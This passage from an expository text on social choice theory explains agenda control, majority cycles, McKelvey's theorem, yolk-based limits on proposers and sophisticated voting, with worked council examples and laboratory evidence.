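Outcomes improved far more than individual votes did, partly because of how Lupia defined a good outcome. If the proposer decided that a proposal wasn't worth the cost, the fallback stayed and automatically counted as the outcome an informed majority would prefer. There were 246 votes in the 40 trials without information but only 289 in the 80 trials with costly proposals, which suggests that proposers often chose not to propose. The cost of proposing therefore seems to have improved outcomes by discouraging proposals as well as by informing voters.

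The evidence on endorsements comes from an exit poll Lupia conducted in California in 1988, when five competing insurance reforms were on the ballot. Some voters couldn't answer questions about the details of the reforms but knew where prominent groups stood. They voted much like otherwise similar voters who knew the details. This fits the theory, although people who follow endorsements may differ from other voters in ways the poll didn't measure.

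The model assumes that the endorser knows everything and never lies. Lupia acknowledges that people with the resources to inform voters sometimes have a reason to mislead them.

### A proposer who also supplies the evidence

Often the chooser knows what the proposal is but isn't sure whether it would be good for her. For example, a legislator may have no settled view on a technical bill and rely on studies from the interest group that drafted it. Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023) model this situation in *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*. The proposer decides what a study will test, and the chooser sees the true result.

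With squared losses, a chooser who is unsure of her own ideal point c accepts any offer up to twice its expected value. If c is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, its expected value is 0.5 and she accepts an offer of 1. The proposer gets everything it wants and has no reason to commission a study. Uncertainty about c protected the chooser when only the proposer faced it, but here she gains nothing from the proposal, because her expected loss is 1/3 whether she accepts or refuses.

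Evidence becomes useful to the proposer when the chooser might want to move the other way. Suppose the chooser's ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. Its expected value is 0, so without evidence she refuses every offer above the fallback, and the proposer's loss is 1.

The proposer's best study answers a single yes-or-no question: is her ideal point above −1/3? The answer is yes two times in three. She then knows that it lies between −1/3 and 1, with an expected value of 1/3, and accepts an offer of 2/3. If the answer is no, the fallback stays. The proposer's expected loss is

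1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (1 − 2/3)² = 11/27

or about 0.41. A study that revealed her exact ideal point to both sides would leave the proposer with a loss of 0.58. If only she learned it and the proposer made a single offer, its loss would be 0.70.

The yes-or-no study works by grouping choosers who want to move slightly away from the proposer with those who want to move towards the proposer. If the question were whether the chooser's ideal point is above 0, a yes would justify an offer of 1, but the answer would be yes only half the time. A risk-averse proposer prefers a vaguer question that more often produces a yes.

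None of this information makes the chooser better off on average. After a yes, the offer is twice the expected value of her ideal point, so it is only as good for her as the fallback. The evidence is honest and she interprets it correctly, but the proposer chose a study that would give her just enough reason to accept.

Kim and colleagues stress that the proposer has to commit to the study in advance and report the result truthfully. If the proposer learned the answer privately and told the chooser, she would have no reason to believe it, because the proposer wants a high outcome whatever the truth is. In this model, an interest group that can hide unwelcome findings is therefore less persuasive than one that can't.

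### Approving what someone else has studied

Managers often approve proposals they haven't examined, even though they could reject them. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). A manager who keeps the right to decide can still lose control to a better-informed subordinate.

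In their model, a manager and a subordinate choose among several projects that look alike until someone studies them. At least one is so bad that neither person would pick at random. The subordinate learns what every project is worth with probability e, and the manager does so with probability E. If the manager learns this, she chooses her own favourite. Otherwise she accepts the subordinate's recommendation, since his favourite is on average good for her too.

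If her favourite project is worth B to her and his is worth a fraction α of that, her expected benefit, before the cost of her own effort, is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Suppose E is 25%, e is 80% and α is 0.6. She picks the project 25% of the time. She follows his recommendation 60% of the time, and in the remaining 15% neither knows enough to do anything. He has most of the real authority, although she could overrule any of his recommendations.

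The subordinate's power differs from the highway department's in the bridge vote because the voters knew what they were approving and the manager doesn't. She accepts his proposal because she expects his goals to be close enough to her own, and she sometimes approves a project that she would have replaced if she had studied the alternatives.

She could take back control by studying more, but this takes time and also leads her subordinate to do less research. He benefits from being informed mainly when she is uninformed, because otherwise she makes her own choice. If she raises E from 25% to 50%, his benefit from becoming informed falls by a third. A manager may therefore gain from having too little time to check everything.

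Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that shift real authority to the subordinate. A manager with many subordinates has less time for each decision, and an urgent decision leaves her little chance to investigate. She can also lose real authority by starting her own work too late. They note that outside members of a thesis jury who get involved only once the document is finished usually have to accept it.

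### A chooser who sees only what others submit

A chooser is in the most difficult position when it has no idea what was left out. A university can judge the candidates that a department puts forward, but it may never hear of someone the department would rather not hire. In *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, Guo and Shmaya (2023) looked for the best acceptance rule in this situation, assuming that the department can hide candidates but can't invent them.

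The university doesn't know how many candidates exist or how good they are likely to be, so it can't maximize its expected payoff. Instead, it tries to limit its regret, which is the difference between what the best available candidate is worth to it and what it gets. The best rule is the one whose worst-case regret is smallest.

Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1. Candidate A is worth 1 to the department and 0.5 to the university. Candidate B is worth 0 to the department and 1 to the university. The department may propose only one person.

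If the university's rule is to approve A, the department hides B whenever both are available, and the university's regret is 0.5. If the rule is to reject A, the university's regret is also 0.5 whenever A is the only candidate. Approving A some of the time doesn't solve the problem, because the department gets nothing from B and would propose A for even a small chance of approval.

The university can do better if every candidate is worth something to the department. Suppose each is worth at least 0.4 to the department, and B is now worth exactly that. Under Guo and Shmaya's two-tier rule, the university then approves anyone worth at least 0.625 to it, and anyone else with a probability of 0.4 divided by the candidate's value to the department. A's chance of approval is therefore 40%, so the department gains nothing by proposing A and hiding B, whom the university would approve for certain.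 The worst-case regret falls to 0.375.

Under this rule, the more the department likes a lower-tier candidate, the lower that candidate's chance of approval.

Allowing several proposals helps more. Go back to the original case, where B is worth nothing to the department. The university announces that if it sees only A, it will approve A with a probability of one half. If it sees both candidates, it will toss a coin between them. The department's expected payoff is 0.5 either way, so it has no reason to hide B. The university's regret is now 0.25 in both cases:

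- If A is the only candidate, the university could have had 0.5 and expects 0.25.
- If both are available, it could have had 1 and expects 0.75.

The second proposal helps because the university can discourage the department from pushing A by sometimes hiring B. With only one proposal, it would sometimes have to hire nobody, which is worse for the university than hiring B.

Under the general rule, when the department proposes several candidates, the university promises it the highest expected payoff it could have got by proposing any one of them alone. Subject to that promise, the university chooses the mixture that is best for itself. Guo and Shmaya prove that letting the department propose at most two candidates is enough to achieve the lowest possible worst-case regret, although a longer list can still improve the result in particular cases.

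All of this depends on the university keeping its word. Once it has seen both candidates, it would rather hire B than toss a coin. If the department expects the university to hire B, it will propose only A. If the university can commit to rejecting everyone but not to hiring the worse of two candidates, its worst-case regret goes back to 0.5, the same as when only one proposal is allowed.

In the earlier case, the proposer offered the chooser a full menu to avoid a veto, because the proposer didn't know what she wanted. But here the department knows which candidate the university would pick, so letting the university choose freely gives the department a reason to leave that candidate out.

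Organizations rarely toss coins over appointments or investments, but their procedures can have a similar effect. Guo and Shmaya cite a 1986 survey of twelve large manufacturers by Marc Ross, which describes a hypothetical employee who could propose only one of his several ideas for saving energy. He chose a small project because a larger one would need enthusiastic support from several levels of management, and he had seen from other people's proposals that managers gave cost-cutting a low priority. The case is only an illustration, but it suggests how a company can make approval uncertain for the projects that employees are most tempted to push.

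## Majority cycles and the order of votes

In the cases so far, the proposer gained by choosing which options to put forward. When a group votes on several options two at a time, the order of the votes can matter just as much, even if every option is on the agenda.

### A cycle with three options

Suppose a town council has money for one project: a bridge, a library or a swimming pool. Its three members rank the projects as follows.

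| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Bridge | Library | Pool |
| Ben | Library | Pool | Bridge |
| Carla | Pool | Bridge | Library |

Ann and Carla prefer the bridge to the library, Ann and Ben prefer the library to the pool, and Ben and Carla prefer the pool to the bridge. This is a majority cycle. Each member has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences go round in a circle, so there is no Condorcet winner.

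Suppose the council votes on two of the projects and then puts the winner against the remaining one. If the members vote for the project they prefer in each pair, the project that enters last always wins.

| First vote | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge beats library | Pool beats bridge | Pool |
| Library beats pool | Bridge beats library | Bridge |
| Pool beats bridge | Library beats pool | Library |

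A chair who sets the order can therefore have any of the three projects by holding it back until the end.

Adding an option can also change the result, even if the new option loses. *Equilibrium Agenda Formation* (Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, 2001) gives an example from the US House of Representatives in the 1950s. A bill would have provided federal money for local public schools, and an amendment by Representative Adam Clayton Powell would have denied the money to schools that practised segregation. Suppose majorities preferred the original bill to no funding, the amended bill to the original, and no funding to the amended bill. The bill would pass if no one proposed the amendment, but if someone did, the House would adopt the amendment and then defeat the amended bill.

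The members' real preferences are harder to establish because, as Dutta and colleagues note, some who opposed school funding may have voted for the amendment in order to sink the bill.

### The flying club

A chair can also ask voters to choose between groups of options. Suppose the chair first asks the council to choose between the bridge and a building, leaving the choice between the library and the pool for later. If members judge each group by the project they like best in it, Ben and Carla vote for a building, and the library then beats the pool. If the chair first asks whether to build the library or something else, Ann and Carla vote for something else, and the pool then beats the bridge. If the chair asks about the pool first, the bridge wins.

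The economist Charles Plott and the lawyer Michael Levine tried to influence a real decision in this way. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) describes a large flying club they both belonged to. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote how many aircraft to have and which types. Earlier discussions had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly about those. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda.

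*On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, an earlier working paper by Levine and Plott (1975), presented the club's decision as an application of their theory. They claimed that the way an agenda groups alternatives strongly influences what a committee chooses, and that this influence is regular enough for a mathematical model to capture.

One meeting can't show what the same members would have chosen under a different agenda, so Plott and Levine also ran several series of laboratory experiments. They concluded that, "within a range of circumstances", someone who controls only the agenda can apparently control a group's decision, but said they didn't yet know how wide this range was or exactly what principles explained the influence.

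### Why two dimensions have no stable winner

The council's three projects don't lie on a line, but cycles also arise over amounts of money when the group decides more than one amount at a time.

Suppose the council must decide how much to change spending on roads and parks. Each budget is a pair of changes in millions of dollars, with roads first. Ann wants no change in either, so her ideal point is (0, 0). Ben's is (10, 0) and Carla's is (5, 9). Of any two budgets, each member prefers the one closer to their ideal point, measured in a straight line.

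The three ideal points form a triangle. No point lies on all three of the lines that extend its sides, so every budget is off at least one of them. Moving the budget straight towards that line brings it closer to both members whose ideal points are on it. Those two members are a majority, so every budget loses to some other budget. For example, (5, 3) lies above the line through Ann's and Ben's ideal points. Cutting parks by $1 million, to (5, 2), reduces the distance to each of those points from 5.83 to 5.39.

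A median line has no more than half the voters' ideal points on either side. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) explain in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that a point is unbeatable if and only if every median line passes through it. When the options lie along a single line, an unbeatable point only has to be at the median, but in a plane it has to be at the median in every direction at once. Grofman and Feld note that with an odd number of voters, such a point must also be some voter's ideal point.

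This can happen if the voters are arranged symmetrically. Suppose one of five voters has an ideal point at (0, 0) and the other four have ideal points 10 units to the north, south, east and west. Nothing beats (0, 0), because any move towards one of the four is a move away from the voter opposite, and the voter in the middle is against every move.

But Saari (1997), in *The generic existence of a core for q-rules*, shows that a slight change in one voter's preferences can remove the stable point. In this example, moving the eastern voter from (10, 0) to (10, 2) is enough. The northern, eastern and western voters then all prefer (−0.1, 1) to (0, 0), and no other point is stable either.

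Committees with an even number of members are somewhat more stable, because a proposal needs more than half the votes to win. If four voters' ideal points are the corners of a four-sided figure, no proposal can get three votes against the point where the diagonals cross. Such a point still exists after small changes in preferences.

### Three votes to a worse budget

Suppose the council's current plan is (5, 3) and the roads department drafts every alternative. The winner of each vote then faces the next alternative. The table gives each member's distance from the budget, so a smaller number is better for that member.

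| Budget (roads, parks) | Ann | Ben | Carla | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3), the starting plan | 5.83 | 5.83 | 6.00 | |
| (1, 5) | 5.10 | 10.30 | 5.66 | Ann and Carla |
| (3, −4) | 5.00 | 8.06 | 13.15 | Ann and Ben |
| (16, 4) | 16.49 | 7.21 | 12.08 | Ben and Carla |

Every proposal wins by two votes to one, yet all three members like the final budget less than the one they started with. Spending on roads goes up by $16 million, which is $6 million more than even Ben wanted.

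The path works because each vote leaves one member much worse off. Carla would never have accepted (16, 4) in place of (5, 3), but the second vote leaves the budget 13.15 units from her ideal point, and she prefers (16, 4) to that. In the setter model, a proposer benefits when the fallback is bad, and here the department uses the early votes to make the fallback worse.

Besides setting the order of votes, the department must be the only proposer and be able to stop the voting when it likes. Otherwise, any member could propose going back to (5, 3) after the third vote and win unanimously.

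The department would also be thwarted by a rule that the original plan must be included in the final vote. Feld and colleagues point out that British and American parliamentary procedure normally has such a rule. Whatever happens in the earlier votes, a majority must then prefer the outcome to the original plan. The proposer can do no better than a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, as in the setter model. Members who anticipate the later votes may also vote against the first step.

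### What McKelvey proved

In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that paths like this one are the normal case in a plane. He considered options that differ on at least two dimensions and voters who prefer points nearer their own ideal. If every point loses to some other point, then for any two points x and y, a finite series of proposals leads from x to y, and each proposal beats the one before it in a majority vote.

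In the proof, a proposer can start from any point and find another that beats it and is further from the centre of the voters. By repeating this, the proposer can move the outcome as far out as they like. Once it is far enough out, a majority prefers the target to it, wherever the target is.

In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) replaced the assumption about distance with two weaker conditions: small changes in an option make only small differences to how much a voter likes it, and no two voters have the same preferences over any small region. Under these conditions, a path connects almost any two points. It can even end at a point that every voter likes less than some other available point, such as (16, 4) in the council's case.

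The theorem shows that a path exists if voters judge each pair on its own. It doesn't imply that anyone will find the path or want to follow it, and it sets no limit on the number of votes needed. It is often called a "chaos theorem", but Dutta and colleagues note that scholars disagree about whether the name is appropriate. The theorem doesn't mean that politics is chaotic, and a proposer who used it to reach a chosen outcome would be exercising a great deal of control.

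McKelvey and Norman Schofield extended this work to voting rules that require more than a simple majority. McKelvey and Schofield, in *Structural Instability of the Core*, asked how many dimensions it takes before stable points almost always disappear. If a proposal needs q votes out of n, their answer was at most

2q − n + 1

dimensions. For a simple majority of three voters, q is 2 and the formula gives two dimensions. They also found that with one more dimension than it takes to remove the stable points, cycles almost always reach into every part of the space.

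Banks (1995), in *Singularity theory and core existence in the spatial model*, showed that the proofs behind these numbers were wrong. Saari explains that the original method calculated the dimensions for an object slightly different from the set of stable points. He then worked out the exact values. For a simple majority of an odd number of voters, the value is still two dimensions, so the correction doesn't affect the council's case, but it does matter for some larger majorities. If a proposal needs 30 votes out of 35, the original formula gives 26 dimensions, but Saari found that stable points can survive small changes in preferences even in 26 dimensions.

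Requiring a larger majority therefore helps to protect a decision. Saari gives the example of papal elections. When a simple majority of cardinals was enough, disputed elections sometimes produced rival popes, and in 1179 the Church began to require two-thirds. Under a two-thirds rule, a stable choice is possible as long as the number of separate issues is no more than about a third of the number of voters. However, the rule also makes a bad status quo harder to change.

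Paths of majority votes can also lead to a stable point. In *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations*, Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026) studied groups with an even number of voters and a single stable point. They proved that a finite series of majority votes leads to that point from any starting point, even though it may only tie with some alternatives in a direct vote. The proof again assumes that voters judge each pair on its own.

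### How far a proposer can go

The economist Gordon Tullock asked why real votes look so stable if, in theory, almost any outcome can be reached. Part of the answer is that moving away from the centre is much harder than moving towards it.

Feld and colleagues measured the difficulty with the yolk, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. Its centre marks the middle of the voters, and its radius, r, measures how far the group is from having a stable winner. If the radius is zero, all the median lines meet at one point and no other point can beat it. For the council, the yolk is the circle inside the triangle that touches all three sides, with its centre at (5, 2.94) and a radius of 2.94.

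A proposal that is more than 2r further from the centre than the current plan always loses. If the current plan is at distance d from the centre, one vote can therefore take the outcome no further than d + 2r, and k votes can take it no further than

d + 2kr

The council's starting plan is almost exactly at the centre, which gives the following limits.

| Number of votes | Furthest distance the bound allows | Distance on the council's path |
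|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.94 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 11.83 | 7.22 |
| 3 | 17.71 | 11.05 |

The true limits are tighter than those in the table. The department needs at least three votes to get as far out as (16, 4), though the table doesn't rule out two. Any budget that beats (5, 3) must be within 6 units of two members' ideal points. Those two members would then vote against (16, 4), which is more than 7 units from everyone's ideal point.

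Feld and colleagues show that a proposer needs at most two votes to reach any point closer to the centre than the current plan, whatever the size of the yolk. The proposer's freedom to move outwards depends on the yolk's radius. In a larger council with the same centre and a yolk of radius 0.3, the proposer would need at least 19 votes to get as far out as (16, 4).

The path outwards also has to swing back and forth across the space, because the proposals that gain the most distance are on the opposite side of the centre from the current plan. On the council's path, parks spending goes from an increase of $5 million to a cut of $4 million and back to an increase of $4 million. A rule or custom against large changes would make this difficult. Feld and colleagues give an example where the yolk's radius is 1 and no proposal may differ from the current plan by more than 6 units. At a distance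 of 10 from the centre, a single vote can then move the outcome outwards by at most 0.58, compared with 2 without the limit. At a distance of 30, it can move the outcome outwards by at most 0.2.

How much protection this gives depends on how large yolks usually are. Feld and colleagues expected them to be small relative to the spread of the voters' ideal points, and to shrink as the number of voters grows. *On the Approximability of the Yolk in the Spatial Model of Voting* (Hu and Bailey, 2024) cites later work by Craig Tovey showing that the radius tends towards zero with more voters. This result is reassuring for a large electorate but not for a committee of three or five.

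Small committees' yolks are also easy to underestimate. McKelvey's original method of calculating the yolk considers only median lines that pass through at least two ideal points, but other median lines can require a larger circle. Hu and Bailey prove that, for an odd number of voters in a plane, the true radius can be up to about twice the one this method gives. For an even number, the error has no limit. Someone who relied on this method could conclude that a committee was much better protected than it is.

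### Where real committees end up

In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, Fiorina and Plott (1978) tested the theory in the laboratory. They asked 65 five-person committees to each choose a point on a blackboard. Every member had an ideal point and earned less money the further the committee's choice was from it. Each committee started from a point that paid everyone badly. Anyone could propose another point, which replaced the current one if a majority voted for it, and the committee stopped when a majority agreed to adjourn.

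In most of the committees, the members' preferences gave one point that no other could beat. Palfrey's survey of this research, *Experiments in Political Economy* (2014), reports that this point predicted the results better than any of the 15 other theories Fiorina and Plott considered. The committees' choices clustered around it, more tightly when more money was at stake, but most didn't match it exactly. Only seven out of 40 did in one series, and three out of ten in another.

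Fiorina and Plott then moved one member's ideal point a short distance, so that no stable point existed. The results still clustered in the middle, though they should have spread out if stability depended entirely on such a point. We would expect this clustering from the yolk, because moving one ideal point slightly produces only a small yolk.

Later experiments mostly confirmed the clustering around a stable point. Palfrey reports that it also appeared in committees of 23 to 45 members and in committees that could change only one dimension at a time. When every successful proposal cost all the members a fee, however, the results were more scattered, and some committees never left their bad starting point. One reason may be that members voted against improvements because they feared that further, costly changes would follow.

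We learn little from these committees about a proposer with exclusive control, because any member could make a proposal. Palfrey describes an experiment by Roger Kormendi and Plott in which one of the five members could block proposals. The theory predicts an outcome somewhere on the line between the point that would be stable without this power and the powerful member's ideal point, and the results were close to that. When a different member had the power, the outcomes moved accordingly.

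Control over when to stop voting also matters. Dougherty, Kisaalita and colleagues (2018), in *Stopping rules for majority voting*, repeated Fiorina and Plott's experiment with three ways to end voting: a majority vote to adjourn, a 15-minute limit, or a decision by the chair. The chair was the member whose ideal point was furthest from the middle. A computer picked a member at random to make each proposal, so the chair had no special right to propose. Outcomes were still better for the chair when the chair decided when to stop, whether or not a stable point existed.

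Those committees could go on for more than three times as many rounds as the others, but chairs who kept the voting going longer didn't end up closer to their ideal points. Being able to stop at a good moment seems to have helped the chairs. None of these experiments gave one person all the advantages the department has in the council example, where it makes every proposal, knows what all the members want and decides when to stop.

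### Explanations for the stability

The most common explanation for stable outcomes uses the concept of covering. Option A covers option B if A beats B and every option that beats A also beats B. In the council example, (5, 3) covers (16, 4). The uncovered set contains the options that no other option covers, and it tends to lie near the centre. Palfrey cites a re-examination of the older committee experiments in which a large share of the outcomes fell inside this set. But when there is no stable point, the set often includes so many options that the prediction is vague.

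Sauermann (2021), in *Prosociality in Majority Decisions*, agrees that large, arbitrary shifts in policy are rare, but argues that this explanation rests on an incomplete model of behavior, which assumes that voters think ahead and omits their concern for others. That concern can change the preferences that produce cycles. Sauermann and Kaiser cite a model by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer in which majority cycles do not arise if people care enough about justice, even when they are dividing money.

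People also might not bother to vote for small improvements. Ann supports (3, −4) over (1, 5) because it is closer to her ideal point by 0.1 units, or $100,000 in a dispute about millions. If she ignored such a small difference, the second proposal would fail and the department would have to find another path.

If every member ignored gains of less than 0.9 units, the starting plan of (5, 3) would be stable. No proposal can bring two members that much closer to their ideal points, so although a cycle exists in theory, nobody would vote for its first step.

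Palfrey describes a theory of this kind by Stephen Salant and Eban Goodstein, in which a proposal passes only if each member of some majority gains more than a minimum amount. They estimated the minimum from their own experiment and applied it to earlier ones, and the theory fitted those results well. In Eavey and Miller's experiment, most committees chose an equal division. Only that option and the one that self-interest predicts were stable by this standard. The members may therefore have cared about fairness, or the 25 cents at stake may have been too little for anyone to insist on.

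## Voters who look ahead and a proposer who adapts

The roads department was able to move the council from (5, 3) to (16, 4) in three votes because the members judged each pair of budgets on its own. One might object that sensible members would see where the votes were heading.

Suppose the department has to announce its three proposals before the first vote: (1, 5), then (3, −4), then (16, 4). The members can now work backwards from the last vote, where (16, 4) would beat (3, −4) but lose to (1, 5). In the second vote, a yes to (3, −4) therefore leads to (16, 4), and a no leads to (1, 5). Ann voted yes when she compared only the two budgets being voted on. Now she and Carla vote no, and the council ends up with (1, 5), which they both prefer to the original plan.

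In farsighted voting, which the literature calls sophisticated voting, each member votes in whichever way leads to the better final outcome for them, working backward from the last vote (backward induction). If the agenda includes a Condorcet winner, farsighted voters choose it regardless of the order of the votes. *Voting with Random Proposers* (Gersbach and Valkanova, 2024) traces this result to the political scientist Nicholas Miller. When majorities cycle, the proposer still has some influence.

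### What a fixed agenda can reach

This example comes from *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023). A committee has to choose one of four plans, and the current plan is z. The chair makes all the proposals but doesn't vote.

| | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | w | x | y | z |
| Ann | z | w | x | y |
| Ben | x | y | z | w |
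| Carla | y | z | w | x |

Majorities prefer w to x, x to y, and y to z, but all three voters prefer z to w. Majorities also prefer z to x and y to w.

If the voters are short-sighted, the chair can propose y, then x, then w, and win every vote. If they are farsighted and know the list in advance, she gets only y from this agenda. w would lose to y in the last vote, so Ben and Carla refuse x in the second vote to keep y.

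The chair can do better by announcing x first and y second. If the committee refuses x, y will beat z in the second vote. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between x and y, and Ann and Ben vote for x. Ann would rather keep z, but refusing x would leave her with y, which she likes least.

Shepsle and Weingast showed in *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981, published 1984) that, with this method, a proposer who has to fix the agenda in advance can reach only options that the starting point doesn't cover.

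To get x past voters who prefer z, the chair needed a threat, meaning an option that beats z but loses to x. She has no such threat for w, because the only option that beats z is y, and y also beats w. This means z covers w. Similarly, (5, 3) covers (16, 4), so no fixed agenda of this kind could lead a farsighted council to (16, 4).

McKelvey showed in 1986 that this limit can be tight. If the starting point lies among the voters' ideal points, a fixed agenda can move the outcome only a short way, and the more the voters agree, the shorter the distance. His paper, *Covering, Dominance, and Institution-Free Properties of Social Choice*, also found that farsighted voting, competition between two candidates and bargaining in small committees all lead to outcomes in the uncovered set. Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, identified exactly which outcomes farsighted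 voting can produce and showed that they may be only part of the uncovered set.

But these results are about amendment agendas, where the winner of each vote faces the next proposal. Ordeshook and Schwartz objected in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) that Congress often uses other kinds, and that these give the agenda more influence even over farsighted voters. Suppose the first plan the committee accepts is final, and the chair announces w, then x, then y. If the committee refuses both w and x, y beats z. Refusing x therefore means getting y, and a majority prefers x to y, so x would pass. Refusing w then means getting x, and a majority prefers w to x, so w passes in the first vote.

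### A proposer who adapts

A proposer often doesn't have to announce an agenda in advance. She can see how one vote goes before deciding what to propose next, which Ali and colleagues call real-time agenda control. This gives her more flexibility, but she can no longer threaten voters with a proposal that she wouldn't want to make when the time came.

Suppose everyone knows that the committee will vote three times on amendments. In the last round, the chair proposes her favourite among the plans that would beat the standing plan. If z is standing, she gets y; if y is standing, she gets x; and if x is standing, she gets w. The voters can predict this, so they know what each earlier vote will lead to.

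| Plan standing | Outcome with one round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | w | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| z | y | x | w |

For example, suppose z is standing with two rounds left and the chair proposes y. If the voters refuse, z will still be standing in the last round and they will end up with y. If they accept, they will end up with x. Ann and Ben prefer x to y, so the proposal passes.

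With three rounds left, rejecting a proposal leads to x. The chair can again start with y. If y passes, it leads to w, which Ann and Carla prefer to x. The next table shows the votes from there.

| Round | Proposal | Outcome after a yes | Outcome after a no | Farsighted voters in favour | Short-sighted voters in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y against z | w | x | Ann and Carla | Ben and Carla |
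| 2 | x against y | w | x | Ann and Carla | Ann and Ben |
| 3 | w against x | w | x | Ann and Carla | Ann and Carla |

The chair gets her favourite plan, although all three voters prefer z, the plan they started with. In the second round, Carla votes to replace her first choice with x, her last choice, because she expects the chair to propose x again if it fails.

The chair made the same three proposals under the fixed agenda but got only y, because refusing x in the second round meant that y would face w and win. Here the chair can respond to a refusal by proposing x again, so y can't survive.

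The outcome is w in every equilibrium, as long as each member votes as if their vote were decisive. The chair could also start by proposing x or w. Ann and Carla would vote yes in each case, because a no vote always leads to x.

If the three voters could bind themselves to refuse every proposal, they would keep z. But in the last round Ben and Carla would both gain by breaking the agreement and accepting y. Ann knows this, and y is her last choice, so she has a reason to settle earlier. Ali and colleagues do not settle how much voting blocs would weaken a proposer.

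### When the proposer gets everything

The example depends on a property that Ali and colleagues call manipulability. A choice is manipulable if, for every option other than the proposer's favourite, there is another option that both the proposer and a majority strictly prefer. They prove that with k options and at least k − 1 rounds, the proposer gets her favourite from every starting point if and only if the choice is manipulable.

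More rounds of voting usually don't help the proposer when the options are school budgets that differ only in size. The superintendent who got $80 million from a single vote couldn't get more in later rounds, because a majority would oppose any further increase.

When a choice isn't manipulable, being able to adapt may even hurt the proposer. Suppose majorities prefer x to both w and z, w to y, and y to z. If the proposer is committed to offering w and then y, voters accept w because refusing it would lead to y. If she can adapt, voters know that after they refuse w she will propose x instead of y, since she prefers x to y and x would also beat z. They therefore refuse w and get x.

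With two dimensions, the choice is not manipulable if the proposer's ideal point lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' ideal points. A roads department that wants more road spending than any council member is in this position. Ali and colleagues show that with three or more dimensions, the choice is almost always manipulable if people prefer points closer to their ideal. The exceptions are special arrangements, such as four ideal points lying in the same plane.

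The third dimension matters because the small changes that leave the proposer almost equally well off then form a plane instead of a line. On a line the median can be stable, but a plane rarely has a point that no majority wants to leave. In three dimensions, the proposer can therefore find a small move that a majority likes and that leaves her almost as well off. She then adjusts it slightly towards her own ideal point, so that she gains as well.

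So the department could gain by combining roads and parks with a third issue, such as libraries. This can work even if library spending is already exactly what the department wants, because the third issue gives it new ways to divide the members. With enough rounds, it can get close to its ideal on all three issues. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a few rounds will be enough, though, so a real council might run out of time.

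A committee whose choice always has a Condorcet winner is safe from this kind of manipulation, but Anesi and Yu (2025) argue in *No Way Out* that it is more exposed to outside interests. Suppose a committee chooses a policy every year and changes its opinion of a policy only after trying it. An interest group persuades the committee to try the group's policy instead of the Condorcet winner. The old winner still beats every other untried policy, so next year the committee will choose either the old winner or the group's policy. Anesi and Yu prove that the intervention can't backfire in later years. If majorities cycle, the committee might move to a third policy, which could leave the group worse off than if it had done nothing.

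### Adding money

The proposer needs far fewer rounds if she can redistribute money. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla start with $3 each, and the proposer wants as much of the $9 as possible for herself. She needs two votes, and a voter will accept a division that leaves them a cent better off.

| | Ann | Ben | Carla | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 | $0 |
| Outcome with one round | $3.01 | $3.01 | $0 | $2.98 |
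| Outcome with two rounds | $3.02 | $0 | $0.01 | $5.97 |
| Outcome with three rounds | $0 | $0.01 | $0.02 | $8.97 |

With three rounds, refusing the first proposal leads to the two-round outcome, which would give Ben and Carla each a cent less than accepting. So they vote for a plan that costs them almost $3 each.

Ali and colleagues prove that adding transfers makes any choice manipulable, as long as no single voter has a veto. A chair who can attach local projects to a bill may therefore get the bill she wants just by being able to pay other people, and in equilibrium she doesn't have to give them anything. The outcome can also be wasteful. If the chair can decide who benefits from public projects and who pays for them, she proposes every project, even those that cost more than they are worth, and takes the benefits while the voters pay the costs.

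The behavior seen in ultimatum games casts doubt on this part of the theory. Ben and Carla might well give up a cent or two to stop the chair from taking everything. The four-plan example doesn't have this weakness if Ann and Carla care a lot about getting w instead of x.

### Why the last round matters

So far the voters have known when the voting would end. Suppose instead that the committee keeps voting until the chair stops proposing changes or loses a vote. If x is standing, she will propose w, and it will pass. If y is standing, accepting either x or w would therefore lead to w. Ben and Carla prefer y to w, so they refuse both. Starting from z, the committee accepts y and stays there.

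Under the three-round rule, Ann and Carla accepted w because they would otherwise have ended up with x. That threat worked because the chair could propose x in the last round and then had no chance to change it. Without a last round, x can no longer be the final outcome, so the threat disappears.

In *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, Diermeier and Fong (2011) found that a permanent proposer who can keep reopening a decision is weaker than one who can hold only one vote. In their example, three legislators divide $10 in whole dollars, and the current division is (3, 3, 4). The first legislator makes all the proposals and also votes.

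With a single vote, the proposer offers (7, 3, 0), and the second legislator keeps her $3 and votes yes. If the proposer can probably return to the issue later, the second legislator votes no, because once the third legislator has nothing, he has no reason to oppose (10, 0, 0), and she would lose her $3 as well. She therefore protects his share to protect her own. The result is (4, 3, 3), and the proposer gains $1 instead of $4.

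The result depends partly on the model's setup. Diermeier and Fong say that discrete options, such as whole dollars, are critical. They also mention other equilibria, in which the proposer randomizes and eventually gets everything, but these disappear if the legislature has to agree to discuss a policy first.

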